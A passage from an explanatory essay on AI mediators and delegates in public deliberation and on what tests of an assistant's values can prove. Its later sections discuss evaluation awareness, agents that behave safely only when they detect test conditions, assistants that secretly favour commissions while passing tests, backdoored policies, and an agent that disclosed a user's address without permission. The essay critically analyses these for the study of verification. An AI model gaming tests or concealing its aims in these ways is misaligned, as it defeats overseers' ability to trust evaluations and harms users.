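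People approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort participants had put in. Groups also ended up less divided than they began. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the critiques gave minorities more weight than that, possibly because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it.

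Whether this was a fault depends on what the town asked for. The revised statement would misreport residents' views if the town had asked for a proportional summary. But a statement of common ground has to be acceptable to the people who like it least, so one would expect it to give the minority extra attention.

### Several statements instead of one

On Polis, an older online platform, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them, but it doesn't write a statement for the group as a whole. In the high street example, it would probably show three groups, all of which would accept a safer and more pleasant street.

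This keeps the disagreement visible and works for very large numbers of people. But a compromise can appear only if a participant thinks of it and types it in, and, as Tessler and colleagues point out, the software makes little use of people's reasons.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, tried to generate new statements while guaranteeing that sizeable groups would be represented in the result. Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, normally starts from a fixed list of options. Here the options include every statement anyone could write, so the process relies on a language model to predict how a given person would rate a given statement, and to write the statement that would best suit a given number of people within a set of people.

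With n people and k statements to publish, the process looks for the statement and group of n/k people that make the approval of the group's least enthusiastic member as high as possible. It adds the statement to the list, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among the rest. In the high street example, it would choose daily closure twice, each time for 25 of its 60 supporters, and weekend closure once. That leaves ten supporters of daily closure and the 15 people who want the street open. Among these 25, the statement with the highest minimum approval is the one about a safer and more pleasant street. So the smallest group gets a statement, but it's a platitude that they have to share with ten people who wanted daily closure.

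Fish and colleagues call their guarantee balanced justified representation. The process matches each person i with one published statement, ω(i), and gives every statement an equal share of the people, up to rounding. The list passes if there is no group S, possible statement α and rating θ for which

|S| ≥ n/k, and u_i(α) ≥ θ but u_i(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

where u_i is person i's rating. In words, if enough people to fill a quota would all have rated some statement at 6, at least one of them must have a statement they rate at 6. One person sounds like very little, but the condition covers every group of that size, so at most 24 of the 60 can miss out.

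The proof assumes that the model predicts and writes perfectly. If the number of people the model can consider at once is somewhat smaller than one quota, no process can guarantee the result. Even a model that could consider an eighth of the participants at a time might need an exponentially growing number of requests. The proofs of these limits, though, rely on contrived populations in which almost any small set of people has a statement that it alone likes. Real opinions are probably more regular. If they are, the model can work from random samples of people, whose size depends on the length of the list and the complexity of opinion but not on the town's population.

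In a trial, 100 US residents described their views on abortion, and the process, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, condensed them into five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statement that the process matched with them. Eighty-four said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is a strong result for a subject as divisive as abortion, since nearly everyone had a statement on the list that fit their view. A single statement probably could not have fit so many people, so the Habermas Machine had a harder task in trying to find one.

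### Delegates that speak for absent people

Mediators still need people to turn up, read and write. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes most of this work by giving each user a delegate. The delegate interviews its user and keeps a text file of what it has learned. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges it knows enough, and writes an opinion in the user's name. It also ranks the candidate group statements and can add one of its own. It does all this without telling the user at the time. The website then uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from the delegates' rankings.

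Because people and delegates come and go, the count never closes automatically. When a delegate adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every earlier delegate's ranking until that delegate next takes part. The result therefore temporarily includes votes on a statement that neither those delegates nor their users have considered.

By May 2026 the site had 159 delegates, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, reasoning that delegates who know their users should sound different from one another. They didn't compare the opinions with what the users would have written themselves.

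| How the opinion arose | Average similarity (1 = identical) | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate acted alone | 0.745 | 766 |
| A delegate hosted elsewhere acted through the site's interface | 0.747 | 107 |
| The delegate first interviewed its user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that delegates wrote alone began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer files on the user did not make opinions more distinctive. The delegates may mostly have been presenting the language model's usual view of the topic as the user's own.

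That is probably part of it, but the measure is crude. Two opinions can share a stock opening and then disagree, and the software would still score them as similar. Only 33 opinions came after an interview, and people who complete one may have stronger and more unusual views than people who let the delegate proceed without it. The result is only a warning sign, and Low and colleagues say themselves that diversity is an imperfect proxy for faithfulness.

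Their tests of the group statements have a similar weakness. They compared ten ways of producing a statement, using two AI judges and never asking the users themselves. The judges read each delegate's profile and opinion and decided whether a statement represented that user better than a plain AI summary did. The site's own method won 62% of the clear verdicts from a GPT judge and 93% from a Claude judge. An AI summary prompted to be specific won 26% from the GPT judge and 87% from the Claude judge. That gap of 61 percentage points over the same statements makes it hard to trust either judge as a stand-in for the users.

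The same comparison does suggest a trade-off, which also appears in the high street example. Both judges rated the specific summary much more useful to a policymaker (3.9 and 2.9 on a five-point scale) than the site's own winners (2.2 and 1.5), but statements that name an actor or a deadline also give people something to reject.

Low and colleagues also cite a more formal standard from Jarrett and colleagues (2025), under which a delegate represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person present. This makes sense for the group but is a weak check on whether a delegate represents the individual. If a delegate for one of the 60 voted to keep the high street open, daily closure would still win by 59 to 41 or better, and the delegate would pass the test despite arguing the opposite of what its user believes.

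### Talking to an AI before talking to each other

AI can also help people prepare for a discussion they then hold themselves. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text: police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

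Beforehand, everyone read a short briefing and spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask questions. It helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

A language model then scored each relevant message on qualities such as the strength of its reasons, respect for counterarguments and attempts to find agreement. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62% of them scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. Writing alone made no detectable difference to the discussion, and it left people with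 slightly more extreme opinions than the video did.

The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the gap over the video groups was 0.38. In groups without opposing views, the three activities led to similar scores. This is encouraging because groups most need help when they disagree.

The same model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so seven minutes with the chatbot might have taught people to write in a style the model scores highly. Li and colleagues checked the scores against a different Google model and against human readings of 108 messages, and found good agreement, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

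The chatbot could also have steered people. During the reflection stage, 30.1% of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote and 17.4% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the discussion, opinions had moved about equally far in all three conditions and in the same direction on average. The chatbot seems mostly to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway.

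For a town that wants to know its residents' considered views, this matters more than a small improvement in politeness. A mediator or a voting rule combines whatever views people bring to it, and views they have reflected on may be closer to what they would stand by. But the experiment measured how people argued and didn't test whether a group's conclusion matched its members' views any better.

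### Checking that the words are theirs

All the mediators and delegates speak or vote on people's behalf. The easiest way to check them is to ask those people, as Fish and colleagues did. Participants' ratings can reveal a bad statement, but people may approve of one that misrepresents their views.

A shopkeeper who wants the high street kept open to cars could sincerely endorse "make the street safer and more pleasant". If the council then cites unanimous support for a plan to remove cars, it misrepresents the shopkeeper's view, even though the rating was honest. People may also overlook omissions. Someone who wrote that they would accept closure on three conditions may approve a well-written summary that includes only two. A well-written statement can also change readers' minds, so that they approve of it because it matches a view they have just taken from it. The experts in Anthropic's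 trial did something similar when they repeated their agent's arguments as their own.

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) quotes Shutaro Aoyama, a developer of a reflection tool, who calls this danger "ventriloquism with good UX" (a pleasant user interface). In the Habermas Machine's experiments, the researchers found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and how people's beliefs changed. That is reassuring for those experiments, though a strongly biased mediator might do worse. A tougher check on ratings would be to insert a known error into some statements and count how many people object, because high approval is weak evidence of accuracy if few people object to errors.

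People can also correct the tool, and a correction contains more information than a rating. The Habermas Machine invites critiques, and Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members the system's prediction of how they would rank each draft, so they can fix its mistakes. But correcting takes effort. Of the 91 people whose delegates on the Habermolt site had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one, even though the site emails users each week about the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may not have looked. A revision also updates the delegate's file for future discussions but leaves similar opinions in past discussions unchanged, so the more discussions a delegate has joined, the more opinions its user may have to correct.

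Correction works even less well for large summaries, because each person can recognise only their own view. If a government condenses 10,000 consultation responses, a respondent can see whether their point appears but not whether the summary has the balance right. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) cites a case in which language models summarised public comments for an American government agency and often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. It also cites evidence that models pick up common points better than rare ones, such as a serious harm that only a few people mention. These findings come from older models, and current ones are surely better at reading long documents. But the usual automatic scores for summaries count overlapping words, so they might barely change if a summary drops a "not".

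Researchers can withhold some of the participants' ratings and test whether the model predicts them, which avoids relying on anyone's reaction to a finished text. Fish and colleagues had each participant rate five example statements, gave the model four of the ratings along with the person's written opinions, and asked it to predict the fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It did about as well (83.3%) when the ratings came from two people judging the same statement, so it wasn't just learning which statements were popular.

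Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used a similar check for a teaching tool in which students draft a policy and see how 90 real interviewees would probably react. The model's predictions matched the interviewees' earlier answers on two policies 82% of the time. However, the interviews had covered those two issues, so what the model had to predict was partly in its input already. Nobody has checked its predictions for the new policies students write, which include exceptions and compromises and for which the predictions matter more.

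Average accuracy also doesn't show whose views the model gets wrong. In the high street example, a model that predicted the views of the 60 and the 25 correctly but got all of the 15 wrong would be 85% accurate, about as good as these results. Tessler and colleagues worry that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. A tool's makers should therefore report accuracy for each group, using the largest samples for the smallest groups.

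The remaining check is to recompute the result. Anyone with the rankings can run the Schulze method again and confirm the winner, and anyone with the ratings can test a given list of statements for objections of the kind Fish and colleagues define. Recomputing would expose an operator who changed the count. It would miss bad predictions, because it would start from the same predictions, and it would miss a good compromise that the drafting model never wrote.

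The Habermas Machine is easier to check than a system of delegates because its members rank the final drafts themselves. Its operators could publish those rankings beside the predicted ones. An operator of delegates could similarly ask a small random sample of users for their own vote before showing them the delegate's, then rerun the count with those votes. Neither check would show why the underlying model leans as it does, which would take an audit of the model.

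### Objections from democratic theory

A perfectly faithful tool might still be bad for democracy. Lazar and Manuali suspect that people approve of AI-written compromises partly because the text is vague enough to hide their disagreement. They also doubt that politics lacks proposals. People in an experiment have little at stake, and the friendly setting encourages them to compromise. If the wording decided whether a real road closed, they would read it as partisans, and some would try to manipulate the model.

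The evidence partly supports them. The Habermolt comparison found that the statements that seemed most representative were rather unspecific. But the five statements on abortion described distinct positions and people still felt well represented, probably because no single text had to please everybody. The objection is therefore stronger against a single consensus statement than against a list of statements. Lazar and Manuali add that 16% of participants in the abortion trial saw a significant divergence between the statement and their views. This overstates the divergence, because 15 of those 16 people still said the statement captured their view "well" or "very well".

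Their other main objection is about the losers. If the town holds a vote, the shopkeepers can see the count and have some reason to accept the result. Lazar and Manuali ask what reason the shopkeepers would have to accept a language model's verdict, since nobody can inspect or reliably reproduce its reasoning.

Tessler and colleagues would reply that their system includes a well-defined voting rule, which they call a "transparent lever" for deciding how to weigh different perspectives. That answers part of the complaint, since Lazar and Manuali write as if such systems had no explicit rule. But a model still has considerable power over the outcome, because it writes the candidates and predicts the rankings that decide which ones people see.

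This problem grows with the size of the group. To handle 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose seating them at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage over one enormous summary. But if the town divides as before, a typical table would have only one or two of the 150 residents who want the street open. A rule that favours majorities could remove their view in the first round, and the later rounds would then not consider it. Tessler and colleagues say the approach still needs testing in real settings.

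Delegates draw a different objection. Lazar and Manuali accept that AI delegates might track people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do. But they argue that part of the value of democracy is that people change their minds by dealing with those who disagree, and that people don't develop civic virtue by having software take their place. Chwalisz and colleagues, who work on citizens' assemblies, compare the skills involved to muscles that weaken without exercise. They list seven, including self-reflection, listening to others and reaching a shared judgement, and argue that using a delegate exercises none of them. Even an AI summary can get in the way. When one is returned to the group as "what you said", facilitators describe it as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work.

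The evidence that such skills weaken is still limited. Chwalisz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading lowered people's performance once the help ended, but those tasks are quite different from deliberating in a citizens' assembly. They also grant that a tool can replace one skill and free people to use another, as calculators do. They favour using AI in assemblies for live translation, first-draft summaries that the group then revises, and prompts that ask people to examine their own views. Li and colleagues tested a chatbot close to the last of these, and their results support the idea.

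The toolmakers concede much of this. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet may not build trust or empathy, a concern also raised in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. They answer that private, written submissions free people from the pressure to say what others want to hear, and that a human facilitator could edit the machine's draft before the group sees it. Low and colleagues leave open whether delegated discussion can change anyone's mind, but argue that delegates could give people a voice in decisions where they would otherwise have none.

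How good that case is depends on what the tool replaces. A delegate is a poor substitute for attending an assembly if the person would have gone. It may be an improvement for someone who works nights and has never answered a consultation, as long as it doesn't invent their opinion. Similarly, the alternative to an AI summary of 10,000 responses may be a tired official skimming them. Lazar and Manuali still want a higher standard for the machine, because officials can answer for their errors and don't all make the same ones, whereas a popular model could repeat one error in every consultation in the country.

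They conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal decisions but could help people inform themselves and argue in public. That seems too strict for drafting. With only 100 residents, the town could let a mediator propose statements, allow anyone to add their own, and count the residents' actual votes. The 15 might still lose, but they could put their own wording on the ballot and check the count.

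## What a test of an assistant's values can prove

Nobody has a record of an assistant's aims that can be checked the way a vote can be, using the ballots and the voting rule, so anyone who wants to know those aims has to test the assistant. Like a driving examiner who has half an hour to judge how someone will drive for years, the tester has to judge long-term behavior from a brief sample of it.

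Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a "driver's test" for values, a short set of questions that a person could put to any automated agent. They assume that a reward function R captures what the person wants. An agent's policy π is aligned within a tolerance ε if

V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

where V*_R(s) is the most reward the person could expect from situation s onwards, and V^π_R(s) is what they can expect with this agent in charge. If the traveller's best available booking is worth $500 to them and the assistant's choice is worth $480, the assistant is within $20 in that situation.

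A test verifies alignment if it keeps two error rates within stated limits. An agent that falls short by more than ε in any situation must have at most a δ_fpr chance of passing, and an agent that stays within ε everywhere must have at most a δ_fnr chance of failing. Brown and colleagues look for the shortest test that meets both limits. They call verification exact when ε and δ_fpr are both zero, so that no agent with any shortfall passes.

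The definition is about results, not motives. An assistant that booked ideal tickets in every situation would count as aligned, even if it did so only to win customers for its maker.

### Why watching an assistant choose is not enough

Brown and colleagues proved that a tester who only observes an agent's actions can't exactly verify its values with any finite number of observations. An assistant that picks at random between a good ticket and a bad one has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the good one ten times in a row. Over twenty choices, the chance falls to about one in a million, which would satisfy most people, so the proof rules out certainty but not strong evidence. A bigger problem is that twenty choices are no evidence about the next one unless something connects them.

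Brown and colleagues assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it has its own reward function, R′, and always takes an action that is best according to R′. They also assume that R′ and the user's reward function, R, are weighted sums of the same known features. For flights, the features might be price and travel time, and only the weights could differ between the traveller and the assistant. Each test answer then narrows down the assistant's weights, which predict its choices in untested situations.

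It isn't enough for the traveller's favourite choices to be among the best according to R′. If the assistant puts no weight on anything, every ticket is equally good according to its reward, including the worst one on sale. Brown and colleagues therefore define the aligned reward set,

ARS(R) = { R′ : OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R) }

where OPT(R) contains every policy that is best under R. Everything that is best by the agent's reward must also be best by the person's. The two rewards needn't be identical, since an assistant that doubled all the traveller's weights would still make the same choices.

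Their Theorem 1 states that exact verification is possible with any of four kinds of question if the agent is rational and shares the person's features.

| What the tester asks the agent about | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The weights in its reward function | 1 |
| Its reward in particular situations | At most k, the number of features |
| The total reward it expects from situations and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the most situations one action can lead to |
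| Which of two courses of events it prefers | Usually few, because random questions narrow the weights exponentially fast |

In one small simulated world, an agent had to cross an island to a goal without entering the water. Two questions about preferences were enough to verify the values of any rational agent there. The first was whether the agent preferred reaching the goal to continuing to walk, and the second was whether it preferred a longer walk to entering the water.

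### Two questions about a flight

Suppose the traveller values an hour at $30 and cares only about price and travel time. The tester asks the assistant whether it would pay $300 more for a flight that saves 12 hours. Those hours are worth $360 to the traveller, so the right answer is yes. The tester then asks about paying $300 to save 8 hours, which are worth $240, so the right answer is no.

Let a be the weight the assistant puts on saving a dollar and b the weight it puts on saving an hour. It gives both right answers only if 12b > 300a and 8b < 300a, or

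25a < b < 37.5a

The answers rule out an assistant that ignores prices or prefers high ones, because a zero or negative value of a cannot satisfy this condition. They also show that the assistant values an hour at between $25 and $37.50. It will choose as the traveller would whenever the faster flight costs less than $25 extra, or more than $37.50 extra, per hour saved. If every pair of flights on sale falls outside that range, the two questions are enough to prove that the assistant will always choose between them as the traveller would.

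The assistant and the traveller may disagree inside the range. An assistant that values an hour at $37 will buy a flight that costs $36 for each hour saved, and the traveller loses $6 an hour. The loss is always below $7.50 an hour, so if no choice involves more than 8 hours, the assistant is aligned within $60. Asking about 10.5 and 9.5 hours instead of 12 and 8 would tighten this limit by narrowing the range to roughly $28.60 to $31.60.

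Now give the assistant a third feature, the commission that an airline pays its maker, with a weight of m for each dollar. If it weighs a dollar of the price at 1, it prefers the faster flight when

b × (hours saved) − (extra price) + m × (extra commission) > 0

If both flights in each test question pay a $20 commission, the extra commission is zero, so the last term is zero whatever m is. An assistant that ignores commissions then gives the same answers as one that chooses almost entirely by commission, and adding more questions of this kind wouldn't distinguish them.

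Later, the assistant finds two equally long flights, one for $400 with no commission and one for $450 with a $10 commission. If m is 6, the commission adds 60 to the second flight's score and the higher price subtracts only 50, so the assistant buys the second flight. Because m could be any size, passing the test puts no limit on how much the traveller might lose.

Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. They reply that features can be very complex, and that newer techniques let a robot detect when its features can't explain what a person wants and ask for what is missing. Those techniques help when the robot has overlooked something the person cares about, but in the case of the commission, the assistant responds to something the tester overlooked.

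A tester could do better by randomly varying everything the assistant can observe about a flight, including details that don't matter to the traveller. An assistant that chooses flights by commission would then start giving wrong answers, even if nobody had suspected commissions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly draws on the philosopher Karl Popper to argue that researchers should treat a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests, which are roughly tests that the system would probably fail if the claim were false. The two flight questions are a fairly severe test of how the assistant values time, but they don't test whether commissions influence its choices.

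Tests also get worse when nobody can write down the person's reward function. Brown and colleagues built tests from comparisons between simulated car journeys. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. Real people may answer inconsistently or care about things missing from the features used to describe the journeys, and either would make a test less accurate.

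Rationality is a lot to assume about a language model too, since its answer can change with the wording of a question. A tester who asks about preferences also has to rely on the model's reply. If passing the test leads to wider use, that reply has consequences, so a rational agent that pursued commissions would have a reason to answer as the traveller would.

### When behaviour depends on signs of a test

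An assistant can behave differently under test without any plan to deceive, just by responding to details that tend to appear in tests, such as round prices, an invented airline or an inbox with only ten emails. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) works out how it affects the conclusions testers can draw.

The model writes an assistant's policy as π_θ(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the interaction so far, h, and any sign of testing, z. The symbol θ stands for whatever lies behind the behaviour, such as an objective or a set of rules. The theorem has three assumptions:

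- The testers observe behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible θs include some whose policies can depend on z.
- At least two θs produce the same behaviour throughout the test and different behaviour somewhere outside it.

A test limited to those interactions therefore cannot distinguish the two θs by behaviour alone. The probability of any test record depends on the tester's moves and the assistant's responses. Both are the same under either θ, so every record is equally likely under either, and no way of scoring the records does better than guessing. From a perfect score, we can conclude only that the assistant has one of the policies that comply under this test.

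The last assumption is nearly the conclusion itself. The argument would also work for an assistant that ignored z, just as a driving test on dry roads can't separate two drivers who differ only on ice. Evaluation awareness adds a reason to expect the difference to lie in exactly the situations the tests don't cover. A tester can usually reduce uncertainty by asking more questions, but more questions won't help if they all share the sign that triggers good behaviour.

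Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time once the agent is in use. One version of the agent always avoids the lava, while another avoids it when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

| | Failures in the test | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
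| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. Santos-Grueiro designed the second agent to behave this way, so the simulation shows what a test can miss, but not how often trained systems behave like this. There is some evidence that the worry applies to language models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety tests.

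The same paper by Santos-Grueiro contains a more encouraging result, which limits how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ:

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

Here V is the largest difference between the two settings in how often the assistant takes an action from any given set. I(Z; R) measures how much the assistant's observations reveal about which setting it is in, when both are equally likely. If the assistant's only clue is a single yes-or-no signal, the limits are as follows.

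| How often the sign is right | Largest possible difference in behaviour |
|---|---|
| 50%, no better than chance | 0 points |
| 55% | 10 points |
| 75% | 51 points |
| 90% | 86 points |

Making a test more realistic is useful even if some clues that it is a test remain. If a tester could replay real requests so faithfully that no clues remained, the assistant would have to behave the same, on average, in the test as in real use.

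A test of 3,000 bookings will most likely miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 bookings. If an assistant makes no mistakes on 3,000 representative bookings, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. One traveller might be happy with that, but a company that handles a million bookings a day could still have a thousand failures daily. Großmann similarly argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough for systems that people use millions of times.

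### What the undecidability proofs rule out

Several recent papers conclude that nobody could ever verify an AI system's alignment. Many of their arguments start from Rice's theorem, published in 1953. Rice proved that if a yes-or-no question about a program's behaviour has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every possible program. Whether a program ever prints the letter X is one such question.

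*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why no alignment checker can be perfect. Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could write an assistant that runs a copy of the checker on the assistant's own code, then misbehaves if the checker approves and behaves well if it objects. The checker would be wrong either way, so it couldn't be perfect.

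Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can certify every system, but we can still check some systems for particular properties. Suppose an agent can pay for things only through a short program that refuses any charge above $200. Someone who reads the program can prove that no single charge will exceed $200, however the language model behaves. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the proof only has to work for this one program.

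Melo and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They want developers to build AI systems from parts with proven properties, instead of training a system and trying to verify it afterwards. In one of their designs, a judge program checks each output and replaces any bad one with a safe default. The guarantee covers only what the judge checks, so a limit of $200 per charge would still allow ten tickets at $150 each. They also recommend a hard limit on the number of steps, because a model that always finishes its answer can become an agent that never stops once someone runs it in a loop.

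With such a limit, a checker could in principle try every input. But at 8 bits per character, there are 2^1600 possible requests of 200 characters, or about 10^481, so the practical obstacle is the amount of computation. Other papers have tried to prove that this obstacle can't be overcome either.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for checking alignment can be sound, complete and tractable when the requirement covers an unlimited range of inputs, although any two of these properties are possible together. A procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system.

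Agarwal notes that the part of the argument based on Rice's theorem doesn't cover deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision. The relevant result for these models is that checking neural networks is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no procedure can be both exact and fast on every network. But the network behind a given assistant may not be one of the hard cases, and a developer could choose a design that is easier to check.

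Agarwal argues that an aligned and a misaligned system could agree on every input a tester tries, however many that is. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who tries no inputs in that range can't tell them apart.

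But Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, and a checker that can read the threshold θ doesn't need to test anything. A tester who can't read θ could still try the input 0.05, which settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. Agarwal's proof makes the task harder by setting the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems only after the tester has chosen the inputs.

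A few tests can also support broad conclusions if the agent is known to be rational. Brown and colleagues proved that two specially built test environments are enough to verify such an agent across infinitely many others that share the same situations and reward. The tester has to see everything the agent would do in both test environments, which is hardly realistic for an assistant on the open internet. Still, the proof shows that finite evidence can support a conclusion about unlimited cases when the assumptions are strong enough.

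Agarwal offers an experiment as confirmation of the trilemma, but it has a similar gap. The experiment used a quick method that computes guaranteed but loose limits on a network's output. The method certified 49% of the region where the output was supposed to stay above a threshold, and was inconclusive on larger portions. But the network had only two inputs and one layer of 32 units, so another method could easily have checked it exactly. The units divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 pieces, and the output changes linearly within each piece, so checking the corners of every piece would show whether the output ever falls below the threshold.

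*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) also considers systems that rewrite themselves, and argues that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. For systems that don't change, the paper proves that no procedure can verify safety across all possible finite machines at once. It acknowledges that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed machine, though the search may be impossibly long.

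For systems that do change, the paper proves that no procedure can decide, for every system, whether certain kinds of modification leave its safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even when we know a system is safe now, no procedure can decide whether it will be safe after its next modification. The paper's own example contradicts this inference. It calls a program "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so if we know a program is safe now, we can always correctly predict that it will be unsafe after the modification. The difficulty is in finding out whether the program was safe to begin with, which the inference assumes we already know.

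A certificate can also remain valid when the system changes. A company could retrain the model behind an agent every week, and the $200 limit would still hold as long as the model could not alter the payment program.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) includes a theorem that for any countable list of alignment techniques, there is a policy that none of them can align. Its proofs use specially constructed policies, some with unsafe behaviour hidden behind a secret key. These policies are a good reason to worry about sabotage, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such a policy. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from related theorems that sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But a laptop is expressive in the same sense, since it can run any program that fits in its memory, yet people correctly predict that its calculator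 will add.

Großmann is more careful, noting that these are worst-case results. They leave many restricted systems and properties open to checking but make a general guarantee for open-ended use unlikely. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes computer-checked certificates for narrow properties, including some for agents' actions. One certificate, about how sensitive a system's internal representation of a text is to small edits, was sound everywhere. But it depends on a condition that held for only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, compared with 98–100% of long paragraphs, so a valid certificate may not apply to the message a user sends.

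### Every test needs an answer key

In the flight example, the tester knew that the traveller valued an hour at $30. Brown and colleagues treat the person's reward as the truth and judge the agent against it. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge program already exists, and they say that writing it is the main practical difficulty with their filter.

Suppose the traveller was thinking of hours in a departure lounge when they valued their time at $30 an hour. The 8 hours in the second question were a night's sleep, which was worth $45 an hour to them, or $360 in total, so the right answer was yes. An assistant that understood this would fail the test, while one that had adopted the $30 figure would pass and then cost the traveller $60 each time it turned down such a flight.

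If the key is only slightly wrong, the damage is limited. For example, if the traveller's true value lies between $25 and $35 an hour, an assistant that passed the original test could cost them up to $12.50 an hour instead of $7.50. But testing the assistant can't reveal how wrong the key is. That evidence has to come from the traveller, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't establish what a person wants.

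Großmann argues that testers should fix the key before they see the results, because afterwards people can describe almost any bad outcome as unintended. A traveller stuck in an airport at 3 a.m. may sincerely insist that they would never have wanted their ticket. Fixing the key early makes the test fairer, but people form some preferences only as they choose, so the key can be out of date by the time they book.

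Updating the key creates a different problem if the assistant has influenced the traveller. An assistant that valued an hour at $40 would have failed the original test by paying $300 to save 8 hours. If months of its suggestions raise the traveller's value for an hour to $40, the assistant will pass a new test without having changed.

When an assistant serves a group, the test's answer key also depends on the rule for combining people's views. A mediator that proposed closing the high street every day would pass if the test used residents' average approval, but fail if it used the approval of the least satisfied resident.

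Narrow limits avoid most of these difficulties. A traveller who sets a limit of $200 per charge can state it completely and mean it literally, and a programmer can prove that the agent will keep to it. But an agent that spends $199 on a ticket the traveller hates has still kept to the limit, so the proof doesn't show that the agent will do what the traveller wants.

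## What users can check for themselves

Few users will formally test their assistant, but all of them can check what it did. How much they learn depends on the task. A ticket for the wrong day, for example, is obvious from the confirmation. But users may discover a mistake too late to prevent harm. Muse once gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them over, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). The mistake was obvious from the message, but by the time anyone could check it, the other person had the address.

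Judging whether the ticket was a good buy is harder, because the traveller would have to compare it with flights the assistant never showed them. The same applies when dots watch rental websites for apartments that match a user's budget and preferences, a job OpenAI advertises for them. A list of five decent apartments would look like a success even if the dot had passed over a better one.

The traveller can search for fares themselves, but doing so for every ticket would use up most of the time the assistant was meant to save. Asking the assistant to justify its choice is quicker but is a much weaker check, since the experts in Anthropic's trial readily adopted their agent's arguments. A second assistant from another company could repeat the search, but if the two disagreed, the traveller would have to decide which to believe. Ellis and Huang's subjects did no better than chance at picking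 the better agent.

A pension choice can take decades to judge. Suppose an assistant recommends a fund that charges 1% a year when a nearly identical one charges 0.2%, and the user invests $100,000. If the investments return 6% a year before fees, the user will have about $432,000 after 30 years instead of $543,000. After one year the gap is only $800, which ordinary market movements would hide. Even the final balance is weak evidence about the advice, since a sensible choice can turn out badly. Comparing the fees on the first day would be a better check, but the user would need to know that fees matter and that the other fund exists.

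### The controls on a dot

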